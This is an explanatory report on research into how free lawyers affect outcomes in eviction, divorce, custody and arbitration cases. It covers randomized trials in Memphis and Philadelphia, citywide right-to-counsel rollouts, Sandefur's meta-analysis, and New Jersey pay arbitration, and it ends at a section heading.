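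These figures come from the October 2024 draft. The researchers updated them in May 2026 in *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), an episode of Proof Over Precedent, a podcast from a Harvard Law School research lab. The study was still a working paper at the time. For the months with rental assistance, they now estimate the effect of the offer at 24 points and the effect of use at around 40. For the months without it, they found basically no difference at 180 days. These revisions slightly sharpen the contrast between the two sets of months.

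### Whether the money made the difference

Nobody randomized the rental assistance, so something else that changed in January 2023 could explain the gap. The researchers had expected the program to matter and registered their plan to compare the two periods ten days before the program closed, which makes it less likely that they found the split by searching the data. The mix of applicants did change somewhat, but reweighting the later tenants to resemble the earlier ones widened the gap. The lawyers hadn't become passive either, since they asked for postponements about as often in both periods.

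According to the county's payment records, an offer of a lawyer raised a tenant's chance of receiving assistance by 24 percentage points while the program lasted.

Caspi and Rafkin estimated how much of the lawyers' effect came through those payments using mediation analysis, which compares tenants while statistically holding an intermediate step constant. The offer lowered judgments by about 21 points in the months with assistance and about 4 points after the program closed. Holding receipt of assistance constant reduced the 21-point effect to 14 points in the simplest model and 9 in the most flexible one. On these estimates, rental assistance explains between 41% and 72% of the difference between the two periods. In the 2026 podcast, Rafkin put the share at about half.

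Mediation analysis relies on the strong assumption that tenants who got financial assistance were similar to those who didn't, after accounting for the offer and the other factors in the model. Rafkin's other research gives reason to doubt this. It suggests that tenants on good terms with their landlords were more likely to get the money, partly because the application required documents from both. Those tenants might have avoided a judgment anyway, in which case the analysis would overstate the money's effect.

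The researchers tried to avoid this problem by using the program's backlog. In weeks when many people applied, a tenant's chance of payment fell for reasons unrelated to that tenant. Using only this variation, they estimated that the offer's effect apart from the money was 10 points, close to the mediation result. But the margin of error was about 17 points, so this estimate adds little on its own. They also found that the kinds of tenants whom lawyers helped most in getting assistance avoided the most judgments. The before-and-after comparison remains the best evidence because it doesn't depend on which tenants received payment.

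The money alone doesn't seem to have been enough. Caspi and Rafkin cite two other studies in which rental assistance by itself had only small effects on eviction. A Memphis lawyer could ask the court for a postponement, assure the landlord that a check was coming, and press for the case to end in return. The trial also offered about 200 tenants a counselor, usually a social worker or law student, who could coach them but not go to court. Caspi said on the podcast that counseling was not enough, but warned against reading much into that result. Many of those tenants heard from a counselor long after their cases were over.

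The effect on judgments may also overstate the effect on housing. Landlords can persuade or pressure tenants to leave without a court order, and those departures don't appear in court records. The researchers surveyed tenants at least four months after they applied, and about a quarter of all respondents who had lost their homes had done so without a judgment. Lawyers had almost no measured effect on whether tenants moved, although the margin of error was 16 percentage points. Only 39% of tenants answered, and those offered a lawyer answered more often, so even that estimate is doubtful.

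Tenants nevertheless valued the lawyers highly. After the assistance had ended, the researchers asked 227 applicants to choose between a lawyer and various amounts of cash, knowing that a few of the choices would be carried out. On average they valued a lawyer at $691, about twice what one cost. When asked what they thought a lawyer would do, 63% chose reducing stress, 56% negotiating and 39% beating the landlord in court. A delay can also matter a great deal to a tenant who ends up with a judgment anyway. One disabled tenant, who expected to be evicted regardless, used the extra weeks to find a wheelchair-accessible apartment.

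### Citywide programs

A trial that offered lawyers to 307 tenants can't show the effects of offering them across a whole city, because landlords might file fewer cases, judges might change their habits, and the lawyers might be too busy. Researchers study citywide programs by comparing places that got lawyers at different times, a method called difference-in-differences.

Suppose a city starts offering free lawyers in some ZIP codes. Over the next year, judgments fall from 50% of cases to 40% there, and from 50% to 46% in the ZIP codes still waiting for the program. If judgments would also have fallen 4 points in the first group without the program, the program caused the other 6 points. If the program also raised the share of tenants with lawyers by 30 points, the estimated effect of having a lawyer is a reduction of 6 ÷ 0.30, or 20 points. The estimate will be wrong if the program also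 affects cases in the waiting ZIP codes.

New York's program expanded in this way from 2017. Cassidy and Currie (2022), in *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, found that tenants who got lawyers because of the expansion were less likely to be evicted. According to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, in the 727,703 cases they studied, tenants with a lawyer were 62% less likely to have a judgment for possession against them and 72% less likely to face an eviction warrant, and the money judgments against them were 85% lower. The effects were larger in poorer areas and areas with more noncitizens. About 30% of New York cases have no recorded outcome, as Caspi and Rafkin note, so the estimates could be off if having a lawyer affects whether an outcome is recorded.

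These percentages are reductions relative to the starting rate, not percentage points. On the same scale, lawyers in Memphis reduced judgments by about 65% while rental assistance was available and by roughly 10% afterward.

In *The Effect of Access to Council on Evictions*, Landry uses the same rollout and estimates a 23-point decline in evictions in covered ZIP codes, which is surprisingly large for an average that includes tenants who never met a lawyer. Landry found no significant increase in rents, whereas Collinson and colleagues found that listed rents rose by $22 to $38 a month.

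New York's program has never provided lawyers to every tenant the law covers. In March 2025, 70% of tenants had no lawyer, though some of them earned too much to qualify. The shortage limits what the program can do citywide, even if every lawyer is effective. If a lawyer lowers a tenant's chance of a judgment by 22.5 percentage points, as in Memphis overall, then raising the share of represented tenants from 1% to 30% would lower the citywide judgment rate by only about 6.5 points. Washington State has a similar problem, with tenants still only half as likely as landlords to have a lawyer, according to Population Reference Bureau's *Legal Aid for Evicted Tenants Shows Health Benefits*.

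Kansas City began offering tenants lawyers in June 2022. *Investigating the Impact of Kansas City's Tenant Right to Counsel Program* (2026) compares the city with neighboring towns and finds that the program reduced both default judgments and eviction judgments. Judgments also fell in the neighboring towns, though by less, and lawyers told the researchers that those towns had probably benefited from the city's program, for instance because judges had learned more about tenants' rights. That would make the estimate too small. WashU Public Health's *Right-to-counsel program reduces likelihood of eviction* mentions that rent relief also likely affected eviction rates. If more of that money reached tenants in Kansas City than in the neighboring towns, the estimate would be too large. If lawyers helped tenants obtain it, some of the lawyers' measured effect may not last.

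A Tulsa study may eventually add to this evidence. Its trial registry entry, *Legal Aid in the Eviction Context* (2025), describes providing free lawyers to residents of two ZIP codes between 2020 and 2024. Two ZIP codes are very few for a randomized comparison, and the researchers registered the study more than a year after it ended.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Offered / not offered | What the comparison group got | Effect on judgments or possession | Main weakness |
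|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1993–1994 | 133 / 124 | Nothing | Offer cut judgments by 20 points | Old, and no check that the groups were alike |
| Massachusetts Housing Court | 85 / 99 | Limited help, same-day lawyer | No detectable effect of the offer | Small, with strong help for the comparison group |
| Massachusetts District Court, 2010–2011 | 76 / 53 | Instruction and help with forms | About two thirds kept their homes, against one third | Small, with selected cases |
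| California, 2014–2015 | 280 / 144 | No program help | No detectable effect on possession | Dropped 41 tenants after the lottery |
| Memphis, with rental assistance | 162 / 512 | Emailed information | Offer cut judgments by 21 points | Little reliable data on who moved |
| Memphis, without it | 145 / 321 | Emailed information | Offer cut judgments by 5.5 points, possibly chance | Too small to rule out a moderate effect |
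| New York City rollout | Whole ZIP codes | Later coverage | Lawyers cut possession judgments by 62% | Many missing outcomes, possible spillovers |
| Kansas City | Whole city | Neighboring towns, not covered | Judgments and defaults fell | Spillovers and rent relief |

Chance could explain some of the disagreement. By a rough calculation, a true effect of about 9 points from the offer would be within or close to the margin of error for the old New York trial, the Massachusetts Housing Court, California and the later Memphis period. But three of those four results would then be near the edge of their margins, which would be unlikely, and 9 points is too small to explain the results from the Massachusetts District Court or from Memphis while assistance lasted.

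J-PAL suggests two reasons for the puzzling Massachusetts result. Tenants without full representation could still get a lawyer for the day, so full representation had less to add, and the Housing Court also sent cases to mediators. These reasons explain part of the result, but the comparison group in California got no help from the program, and landlords there won possession just as often.

Screening could also explain the Massachusetts results, since the District Court program sought out tenants it thought it could help. If screening were the main factor, though, the Memphis program should have shown a small effect throughout, because it took almost anyone with a case and enough time. It is harder to tell whether California fits this explanation, because its two reports conflict on whether cases in Los Angeles were screened for merit.

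Differences in local law do not explain why lawyers helped tenants more in some trials than in others, since the pattern is close to the opposite of what those differences would predict. Legal Services Corporation's *New eviction report reveals how local laws shape who stays housed* describes wide variation in notice requirements, timelines and procedural safeguards. California tenants had many more defenses than Memphis tenants and used them, but did not keep their homes more often. Local law also cannot explain why the effect in Memphis fell in January 2023, when there was no other important change in eviction policy.

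The lawyers' style may have mattered in Massachusetts. In the Housing Court, they avoided pretrial motions and jury requests, which can make a case slow and expensive for the landlord. The District Court lawyers were more aggressive. These styles weren't assigned at random, and the courts and clients also differed. In Memphis, the staff lawyers, who specialized in evictions, won more postponements than the outside lawyers, but the difference in judgments was small enough to be due to chance. Postponements continued at the same rate after the rental assistance ended, so delay alone didn't prevent judgments.

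The availability of rent money is the best-supported explanation for why results differ, because in Memphis the effect changed within one court and one program. Rafkin said on the Proof Over Precedent podcast that lawyers in the earlier New York trial could also get emergency rent money for tenants. In a meta-analysis, Caspi and Rafkin attribute a little over half of the variation between studies to whether such money was available. That estimate is fragile because the studies are few and differ in many other ways. The two Massachusetts trials took place at about the same time, so money is unlikely to explain why their results differ unless the two programs had different access to it.

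Brodie and Bowman (2023) argue that "most tenants facing eviction need rent money, not lawyers". They say most tenants have no legal defense to a demand for unpaid rent, and they credit $46 billion in pandemic rental assistance and an eviction moratorium with saving millions of tenancies. The later Memphis results support their claim about legal defenses. Their claim about rental assistance is less certain, because other studies found that assistance alone had little effect. In Memphis, judgments fell most when tenants had both a lawyer and rental assistance.

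Greiner suggested on the podcast that stronger legal defenses might substitute for money by giving lawyers something to bargain with. California's results don't fit this idea well. Lawyers there had the defenses and raised them, and they seem to have won better terms for tenants who left, but they don't seem to have helped more tenants who wanted to stay keep their homes.

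## What a lawyer adds: procedure, law and standing with the court

Tenants' lawyers in California raised far more legal defenses than tenants did on their own, yet landlords won possession about as often whether or not the tenant had a lawyer. Knowing the law that decides a case, such as which defects in a home excuse unpaid rent, is only one thing a lawyer may contribute. Lawyers also know procedure, meaning which paper to file, where, by when and in what form. Lawyers who work in one courthouse for years also get to know its clerks and judges, and become known to them.

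The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur divides what lawyers contribute into two kinds of expertise, a distinction Sida Liu explains in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Substantive expertise covers both law and procedure, and relational expertise means understanding how to get work done through the people involved. Separating procedure from law is also useful, because a litigant can master either one and still fail.

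### The form with the red seal

At the end of an uncontested divorce in Philadelphia in the early 2010s, the filing spouse had to send the court a blank divorce decree for the judge to sign. No legal question remained, since the spouses had either agreed to divorce or lived apart for two years. According to the self-help manual, the form had to come from the courthouse, because clerks would reject one without an official red seal. The manual also said to fill in the names on a typewriter, and anyone who made a typing error had to go back for another form.

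Local lawyers knew that one legal-aid group had made a version of the form that people could fill in on a computer and print in color, including the red seal, and that the court accepted it. Roseanna Sommers, a law professor and psychologist, says in Proof Over Precedent's *Legal Labyrinths Reveal Divorce Filing Woes* (2025) that her team had researched the process for weeks before local lawyers mentioned this. A law graduate who knew the divorce statute and followed the manual exactly would still have thought they needed a typewriter.

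The rule may not even have existed. *Trapped in Marriage* (Degnan, Ferriss and colleagues, 2018) reports that the court told the researchers it accepted ordinary black-and-white forms and that its staff routinely corrected errors. But a family lawyer at the legal-aid group believed in 2018 that the court still enforced the rule. A newcomer could hardly have known whether the rule applied when the court and a specialist disagreed about it.

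The same court also trusted lawyers because they were licensed, whether or not they knew how its clerks behaved. A lawyer could get the $329 filing fee waived by certifying that the client was poor, and for at least part of this period the court accepted that statement without further inquiry. A person without a lawyer had to file a petition with photo identification and proof of a low income.

### The Philadelphia divorce trial

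The researchers gathered these details for a randomized trial with Philadelphia VIP, an organization that matches poor people with volunteer lawyers. Between January 2011 and July 2013, 311 city residents who wanted a divorce, and who said their spouses hadn't already sued them, entered a lottery. VIP tried to find a lawyer for 74 of them. The other 237 got the self-help materials and an offer to answer questions, usually by phone. A few of them were also referred to a reduced-fee lawyer. Most participants had no earnings. About 80% qualified for the simplest kind of divorce, based on mutual consent or a two-year separation.

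Three years later, 46% of the people assigned to be matched with a lawyer had divorced in Philadelphia, compared with 9% of the others. The gap was smaller when Degnan and colleagues included divorces recorded in six other Pennsylvania counties.

| Outcome | Assigned to be matched (74) | Not assigned (237) | Effect of the offer, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce case filed within 18 months, Philadelphia | 54.1% | 13.9% | 44 points (33 to 56) |
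| Divorced within three years, Philadelphia | 45.9% | 8.9% | 40 points (29 to 52) |
| Divorce case filed within 18 months, all seven counties | 60.8% | 36.3% | 31 points (20 to 42) |
| Divorced within three years, all seven counties | 50.0% | 25.3% | 29 points (18 to 41) |

The effects are slightly larger than the plain differences between the columns because the researchers adjusted for the chance of winning the lottery, which fell from 50% to 15% during the trial.

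The gap narrows because many people in the comparison group filed in Cameron and Potter, two rural counties that charged about $85 and handled agreed divorces by mail. Of the 56 filings the researchers found there, 51 came from the comparison group. Philadelphia residents weren't supposed to file in these counties, and a spouse who objected could get the case dismissed. If the court required an appearance, the filer had to make a ten-hour round trip or lose the fee. The seven-county figures are better for judging whether a lawyer helped people get divorced at all, and the Philadelphia figures are better for judging whether people could use their own court.

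About 88% of the assigned group had a lawyer, and roughly 37% of the others found one elsewhere. Using the division explained earlier, we get an effect of having a lawyer of about 79 points in Philadelphia (40.3 ÷ 0.511) and 57 points across the seven counties. The 2018 draft has higher estimates, 87.4 points and 63.9 points, with wide ranges of 71 to 98 and 27 to 90. They come from a model that allows for people who hired a lawyer but never filed. The 87-point estimate looks too high. Of the 65 people in the assigned group who had a lawyer, at most 34 divorced in Philadelphia, and an effect that large would require almost all of those 34 to have got a lawyer only because of the offer.

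Only 12 of the 237 people in the comparison group got a divorce in any of the seven counties without hiring a lawyer or being sued by their spouse, and only one of the 12 did so in Philadelphia.

### Losing without an opponent

The self-help center at the Philadelphia courthouse didn't handle simple divorces. Staff usually sent people who asked for help with one to a law library three blocks away (ten blocks after the court moved in 2014). The library sold a 166-page manual for $16.20, and people with a computer and printer could also get it online. Neither the clerks nor the librarians would say which forms a person needed, probably because they were afraid of giving legal advice without a license. The manual's instructions for drafting the first document were ten pages long. It also said, wrongly, that people had to file in person, at an office that closed at 4 p.m. and wasn't open on weekends.

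The filer then had 30 days to deliver the papers to the other spouse. A couple who agreed to divorce had to wait 90 days after delivery before signing consent forms, and had to file the forms within 30 days of signing. Unless the other spouse signed a waiver, the filer had to wait another 20 days before sending in a "Praecipe to Transmit Record", the form used to notify the judge that the case is ready. Until May 2014, the file then spent ten more days in what the clerks called the "ten-day drawer". A serious mistake in the final papers could mean repeating the 20-day wait. If the filer missed a step, the case stalled, and the court neither dismissed it nor sent a reminder.

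Few spouses contested these divorces. The researchers found 45 divorce cases filed for participants whom VIP had matched with a volunteer, and the other spouse appeared to have a lawyer in only three. Only one live hearing took place across the 45 cases, and judges never ruled on the few contested motions. Of the 37 people in the assigned group who divorced in any county, 30 got an order that only ended the marriage. Disputes over custody, support and abuse went through separate proceedings.

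A capability gap between the spouses therefore can't explain the result. The people who failed weren't outargued, and taking the lawyer away from the few opposing spouses who had one would have changed very little. The result depended on whether people could do what the court required. A defendant who misses the deadline in a debt case loses to a plaintiff who asked for a judgment, whereas people in Philadelphia could fail because of the procedure alone.

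It is less clear which part of the procedure stopped them. Dividing the table's divorce rates by its filing rates suggests that, across the seven counties, about 82% of filers in the assigned group and about 70% in the comparison group went on to divorce. Most of the difference in divorce rates therefore arose before filing. The typewriter and the waiting periods came later, so they mattered mainly if they discouraged people from starting. Degnan and colleagues suspect that people felt too overwhelmed to begin a process that looked so complicated and concerned something as painful as a failed marriage. They call this speculation, as they didn't ask the participants.

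The trial also compared having a lawyer with not having one, rather than one kind of expertise with another. The volunteers filled out forms, arranged delivery of the papers and kept the cases moving. Some of their value may have come from doing this work or getting the fee waived, rather than from knowing the process. There is a little evidence that not knowing the process was a problem. According to Harvard Law School's *Breaking up is hard to do*, James Greiner, who helped run the trial, had first- and second-year law students try the process using only a library's internet access, and they had a lot of trouble too.

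Some participants were confused about much simpler matters, such as whether their spouses had already sued them for divorce. The researchers separately enrolled 60 people who said this had happened, but court records showed an earlier case for only 28. Some of the others may have said it hoping to get a lawyer, but probably not all. The researchers also heard that some people in the main trial might already have been divorced. That would lower the divorce rate in both groups, but the lottery should have spread such people evenly between them.

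Greiner, Degnan and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers*, the published version of the study, that the process was inaccessible without a lawyer even though courts had little to decide. This limits what the trial can show about legal knowledge, which could hardly have made much difference in cases that raised almost no legal questions.

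### Sandefur's meta-analysis

Sandefur looked at a much wider range of cases in *Elements of Professional Expertise* (2015), published in the American Sociological Review. This meta-analysis combines the results of 17 studies from more than four decades, covering about 18,000 civil cases decided by a court or similar body. Some of the studies compare lawyers with people representing themselves, and others include advocates who weren't lawyers.

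The studies differed too much in design, time and place for her to average them, so she compared broad ranges. Her technique, nonparametric bounding, finds the smallest and largest effects consistent with the data. Suppose 20 of 100 litigants have lawyers and 15 of them win, while 24 of the other 80 win. The success rate is 75% with a lawyer and 30% without, a gap of 45 points. But nobody knows how the 80 would have done with lawyers, or the 20 without. If everyone had a lawyer, there could be anywhere from 15 to 95 wins. If nobody did, there could be anywhere from 24 to 44. The effect of giving everyone a lawyer could be anything from 29 fewer wins (15 − 44) to 71 more (95 − 24).

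If we assume that a lawyer never causes anyone to lose a case they would have won alone, the effect in this example can't be negative, and the range becomes 0 to 71. Each added assumption narrows the range but gives critics another claim to dispute.

Sandefur concluded that lawyers' impact is "potentially very large", and "spectacular" compared with what people manage alone, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Attorneys in civil courts make bigger impact working the system*. The word "potentially" matters because the effects may range from modest to very large.

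More surprisingly, she found that knowledge of substantive law explained little of the advantage. Lawyers made the most difference when they helped with procedures that are simple for lawyers, and when their presence led courts to follow their own rules. An earlier review, *The Impact of Counsel* (Sandefur 2010), found that the effect of lawyers varied widely between studies, and that the complexity of the documents and procedures seemed to explain part of the variation. The two findings are compatible, because procedures that are routine for a lawyer can bewilder everyone else, as in Philadelphia.

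Lawyers did better on average than advocates without law degrees, but the difference was much smaller than the one between lawyers and people who represented themselves. This also suggests that mastery of legal doctrine is not lawyers' main advantage. If it were, the advocates' results should have been closer to those of self-represented people. Sandefur told the university's news bureau that lawyers help because they know how to "move paper around" and which office to go to at what time.

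She offers two explanations for why standing with the court matters. The first is that busy courts can stop following their own procedures and rules of evidence, and a lawyer's arrival makes everyone consider whether they ought to apply the law. This fits the California debt cases, in which courts granted many default judgments without the minimum documents. The second is that a lawyer's support works as an endorsement. Judges come to trust lawyers they see often, and some of that trust may pass to a client whom the court would otherwise treat as a delinquent or a malingerer. An endorsement could help clients whether or not their claims are good, while holding a court to its rules should mostly help people whom the rules favor.

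### How far to trust the ranking

Most of the pooled studies are observational: the researchers recorded who had a lawyer and who won, but didn't control who got a lawyer. Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski think the evidence as a whole shows that lawyers help, but they acknowledge that most studies can't fully account for differences between the cases that get lawyers and those that don't. They cite two studies of lawyers for tenants in New Haven, Connecticut. The first, from 1973, found that lawyers had no measurable effect except to make cases longer, while the second, from 1995, found that lawyers were associated with better results. The findings may differ because the court changed in those 22 years, or because different kinds of tenants got lawyers.

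Selection also complicates the ranking of procedure above doctrine. That ranking depends on comparing lawyers' effects in legally simple and complex fields, which differ in many other ways. A complicated dispute often involves more money, which attracts better lawyers on the other side and makes people without lawyers prepare harder. Liu notes that clients in complex fields are also often repeat players, parties that litigate many similar cases. A company that has fought 50 similar claims may already know the procedure, so its lawyer appears to add less. Liu therefore warns against concluding that deep legal knowledge doesn't matter. It may matter a great deal when both sides have it, but comparing people with and without lawyers would miss that.

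The meta-analysis also leaves out everyone whose case never reached a decision on the merits. Most of the Philadelphia comparison group would be missing from such data, as would defendants who default. If procedure stops people before a judge hears them, studies of decided cases will understate its importance.

Randomized trials only partly support the idea that basic procedural help provides most of the benefit of having a lawyer. If it does, full representation should add little for people who already get such help. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, found no significant effect in the Massachusetts Housing Court, which is consistent with this idea, but their District Court trial found a large one. The Philadelphia lottery removed the selection problem, so it provides good evidence that procedure can defeat people with simple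 cases. It is much harder to say whether legal doctrine matters less than procedure in civil cases generally.

### Knowing when not to use a procedure

A litigant may know every available procedure and still not know which ones to use. In *Lawyers, Power, and Strategic Expertise*, Shanahan, Carpenter and Mark (2016) call the ability to choose among them strategic expertise. It means combining knowledge of the formal rules with an understanding of the people and the situation to judge what will help the client.

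Shanahan and colleagues studied 1,794 appeals over unemployment benefits in Washington, D.C., in which workers and their former employers argue before a judge. Employers had representatives about twice as often as workers did. The representative might be a lawyer, a law student or, for some employers, an advocate without a law degree. Both sides generally did better with a representative, but workers gained more than employers did. The researchers suggest that employers can pick up some legal expertise without hiring anyone.

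Represented parties used more of the available procedures, such as giving testimony and introducing documents. Represented employers did better when they used these procedures than when they didn't, but represented workers did worse when they used certain evidence procedures.

The burden of proof may explain this. Under the city's law, unemployed workers qualify for benefits unless the employer fired them for misconduct or they quit without good cause. Suppose a company fires a guard for sleeping on the job, but its only witness is a manager who never saw it happen. If the guard's lawyer calls the guard to testify, the manager can ask whether the guard was asleep. If the lawyer presents no evidence, the employer still has no eyewitness account, and the guard may win. Someone who had read the rules but never watched these hearings would probably have called the guard to testify.

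Another possible explanation is that representatives present more evidence when a case is already going badly, so the evidence results from the case's weakness rather than causing it. Shanahan and colleagues had unusually detailed records of what each side did, but they didn't assign representatives or tactics at random. Their data show that using more procedure doesn't always go with winning, but can't show that the procedures hurt anyone.

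Judgment of this kind probably comes from practice in a particular court. *Does Lawyering Matter?* (2022), a study of written legal arguments, cites earlier research in which lawyers with more experience and with relational expertise in a particular court got better results for their clients. Landlords' lawyers may gain that experience by bringing cases to the same courtroom every week.

Experienced lawyers may also choose better cases. Haire, Lindquist and Hartley's *Attorney Expertise, Litigant Success, and Judicial Decisionmaking*, a study of federal appeals, separates knowledge of the court and its process from knowledge of the law behind the claim. It measures the first by a lawyer's experience in that court. The study notes that a lawyer needs both kinds of knowledge to judge whether an appeal is worth bringing. An experienced lawyer who turns down hopeless appeals will have a better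 record than a novice who accepts them, even if the two argue equally well.

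## One lawyer or two: custody and arbitration cases

Nearly all the studies so far compare people who have a lawyer with people who don't, in places where the opponent usually has one. Giving a tenant a lawyer in such a court both raises the level of representation in the case and narrows the capability gap between the tenant and the landlord. To tell which change affects the result, researchers need cases where neither side has a lawyer, where only one side does, where only the other side does, and where both do.

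Suppose tenants win 20% of cases when only the landlord has a lawyer and 45% when both sides do. If they also win 45% when neither side has one, the tenant's lawyer only cancels out the landlord's, and keeping all lawyers out of the courtroom would have helped tenants just as much. If they win only 30% when neither side has one, having two lawyers helps tenants beyond evening up the sides. Sandefur's idea that courts follow their own rules more closely when lawyers are present could explain that difference.

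The tenant trials mostly can't supply that third figure. Every tenant in the California trial, for example, faced a landlord with a lawyer. The same program paid for lawyers in custody cases in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego. According to the Judicial Council of California (2018), the law required these projects to take cases in which one parent wanted sole custody and the other parent had a lawyer. That is a sensible way to spend limited money if the harm comes from only one side having a lawyer, but it means the program always added a second lawyer to a case that already had one.

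Alaska's courts have treated it as a constitutional problem when the state helps only one parent in a custody dispute. In *Flores v. Flores*, both parents were poor, and the father had a lawyer from the Alaska Legal Services Corporation. The mother asked for a public defender, but the trial court refused because the agency had no money for it. The state's supreme court sided with her, citing the "decided and frequently decisive disadvantage" of a parent without a lawyer, according to a later opinion on FindLaw. In *Dennis O.* (2017), the court declined to extend the rule to parents whose opponents had hired private lawyers. It thought the unfairness in *Flores* came from the state's one-sided help, though the gap between parents may be just as wide when one hires a lawyer privately. The court also pointed to other safeguards, including a self-help center and judges experienced in helping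 people without lawyers.

### Custody cases in Alaska and Washington

Fortson and Payne's study of Alaskan custody cases, *Legal Representation and Custody Determinations* (2019), supports the idea that the gap in representation between the two sides matters most. They report that a lawyer can get a parent a better result, but only if the other parent doesn't have one. They used two years of cases from the Palmer Superior Court, according to the UAA Justice Center's *Academic journal accepts "innovative legal scholarship" from Justice faculty* (2017).

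They measured success by whether a parent got the custody arrangement he or she had first requested. Many earlier studies looked only at the final arrangement and ignored whether the other parent had a lawyer, according to UAA Justice Center's *Fortson & Payne article shows importance of legal representation for both parents* (2018). The original request matters because parents want different things. A father who asks to see his children on alternate weekends, and gets that, has succeeded, but a count of custody awards would record a loss. Custody arrangements also vary widely. In Washington State in 2016, the most common schedule gave each parent equal time, but it accounted for only 19.5% of cases, according to Washington Courts.

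This measure is weak partly because a lawyer may influence what the client requests. *Final Report of the "Impact of Legal Representation on Child Custody Decisions"* (Kernic, 2015) describes a California study from the 1980s in which lawyers often persuaded clients who wanted sole custody to ask for joint custody. A lawyer who persuades a client to reduce a request to something the court will probably grant raises the client's success rate without changing what the court orders.

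Even given the Alaskan result, a parent whose opponent has a lawyer may still benefit from hiring one. If a lawyer on only one side helps that parent get what they want, it will often be at the other parent's expense. A second lawyer could prevent that loss, even if the other parent ended up no better off than if neither had hired a lawyer.

Records from Washington fit this reading. George found in *Residential Time Summary Report* that the division of children's time was similar whether both parents had lawyers or neither did, but when only one had a lawyer, that parent got more time. Parents had agreed on the schedule in the vast majority of cases, so much of the advantage probably came from bargaining rather than persuading a judge. Fathers tended to get more time in contested cases than in others, provided they had a lawyer.

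However, custody cases with two lawyers don't always end in the same arrangements as cases with none. Kernic notes that the 1980s California study and a later one in Maryland both found joint custody more common when both parents had lawyers. In the California study, interviews suggested that requests for joint custody came more from the lawyers than from the parents. The kind of arrangement could therefore change while the average division of time stays about the same. Some of the difference may come from money, since parents who can afford two lawyers can more easily afford two homes suitable for children.

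### Custody after violence by a partner

Kernic studied whether a lawyer helps a mother get protection from a violent father. She started with 31,676 divorce petitions from couples with children, filed between 2000 and 2010 in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. In 3,591 of these cases, police or court records showed that the husband had been violent toward the wife.

To reduce selection bias, Kernic matched women with and without lawyers using a propensity score, an estimate of how likely each woman was to have a lawyer given her recorded characteristics. These included both parents' ages and incomes, earlier police incidents and protection orders, how long the case lasted, whether it went to trial, and whether the father had a lawyer. Kernic paired each woman who had a lawyer with the woman without one whose score was closest, provided the scores were within a quarter of a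 standard deviation. Where possible, she matched each woman with a legal-aid lawyer to two or three women without lawyers. After corrections for who actually had a lawyer, there were 91 women with legal-aid lawyers and 168 matches, and 524 women with private lawyers and 538 matches.

| Court's order | Legal-aid lawyer | Matched, no lawyer | Private lawyer | Matched, no lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
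| No visits for the father | 45.1% | 22.6% | 27.9% | 26.4% |
| Supervised visits | 20.9% | 15.5% | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| Treatment or another program for the father | 73.6% | 36.9% | 37.0% | 22.1% |
| Mother alone makes major decisions | 90.1% | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.7% |

The gaps shrank when Kernic adjusted for remaining differences, such as whether the file contained allegations of violence. Courts were still 85% more likely to deny the father visits when the mother had a legal-aid lawyer, with a 95% range of 17% to 192%. Having a private lawyer made no detectable difference to whether courts denied visits, but it made them 63% more likely to order supervised visits and 36% more likely to order treatment. Kernic suggests that private lawyers may know less about partner violence and may worry more about "friendly parent" rules, which favor the parent who seems more likely to encourage contact with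 the other.

Legal-aid lawyers may also have taken the most serious cases. Even after matching, 69% of their clients' files had substantiated allegations of violence by the husband, compared with 43% of the files of women without lawyers. But documenting violence is part of a lawyer's job, and if that explains the difference, adjusting for it hides some of the lawyers' effect. Of the 1,892 women with private lawyers and complete records, 72% had no close match, so the results for private lawyers apply only to the minority of clients who resembled women without lawyers.

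Because the study matched women partly on whether the father had a lawyer, it can't show whether a mother's lawyer mattered more when the father had none. It does suggest one reason the level of representation could matter even when the sides are equal. Every couple had a police or court record of violence, but about 35% of the divorce files in the private-lawyer sample and 18% of those in the legal-aid sample didn't mention any. Violence was missing from 4% of the legal-aid clients' files, compared with 26% of the files of the women matched to them. If neither parent has a lawyer, they may be equally matched, but the judge may not learn about the violence.

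### Pay disputes in New Jersey

The most detailed comparison of all four combinations comes from disputes over pay. From 1978 to 1995, when New Jersey towns couldn't agree on raises with their police or firefighters, the default was final-offer arbitration. Each side proposed a raise, and a private arbitrator whom both sides had a say in choosing had to pick one of the two. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl collected 814 of these cases in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*.

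Employers won 41% of cases when neither side had a lawyer and 45% when both did. When only the employer had one, it won 71%, and when only the union had one, the employer won 19%. The article sets these results beside other researchers' data from three kinds of disputes:

| Cases | Result measured | Neither side has a lawyer | Only this side has one | Only the opponent has one | Both have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
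| New Jersey pay disputes, 1978–1995 | Employer wins | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% |
| Firings under union contracts, 1979–1982 | Union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Civil claims in Pittsburgh | Share of claim awarded to the plaintiff | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| Custody in two California counties, 1984–1985 | Mother gets physical custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

In all four sets of cases, a side did better with a lawyer than without one, whether or not the opponent had one. The results when both sides had lawyers were closer to the results when neither did than to either set of results with only one lawyer, though only slightly closer in the firing cases. The New Jersey comparison includes only 61 cases in which neither side had a lawyer, and its four-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points. Having two lawyers rather than none might therefore have made a moderate difference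 there in either direction.

Raw win rates could mislead if parties with lawyers also made more reasonable offers. For the 620 New Jersey cases with recorded offers, Ashenfelter and colleagues used a model in which the arbitrator decides what raise would be fair and then picks the closer offer. If the town offers 4%, the union asks for 7% and the arbitrator thinks 5% is fair, the town wins. If the union's lawyer persuades the arbitrator that 6% is fair, the union wins. After adjusting for the offers and the year, they found that a lawyer raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. In the model, this is equivalent to a union lawyer raising the arbitrator's idea of a fair raise by 2.1 points, or an employer's lawyer lowering it by 2.5. Ashenfelter and Dahl, in *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents*, also conclude that a second lawyer fully offsets the first, but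 they studied the same New Jersey system, so this isn't independent confirmation.

### Why both sides hire lawyers

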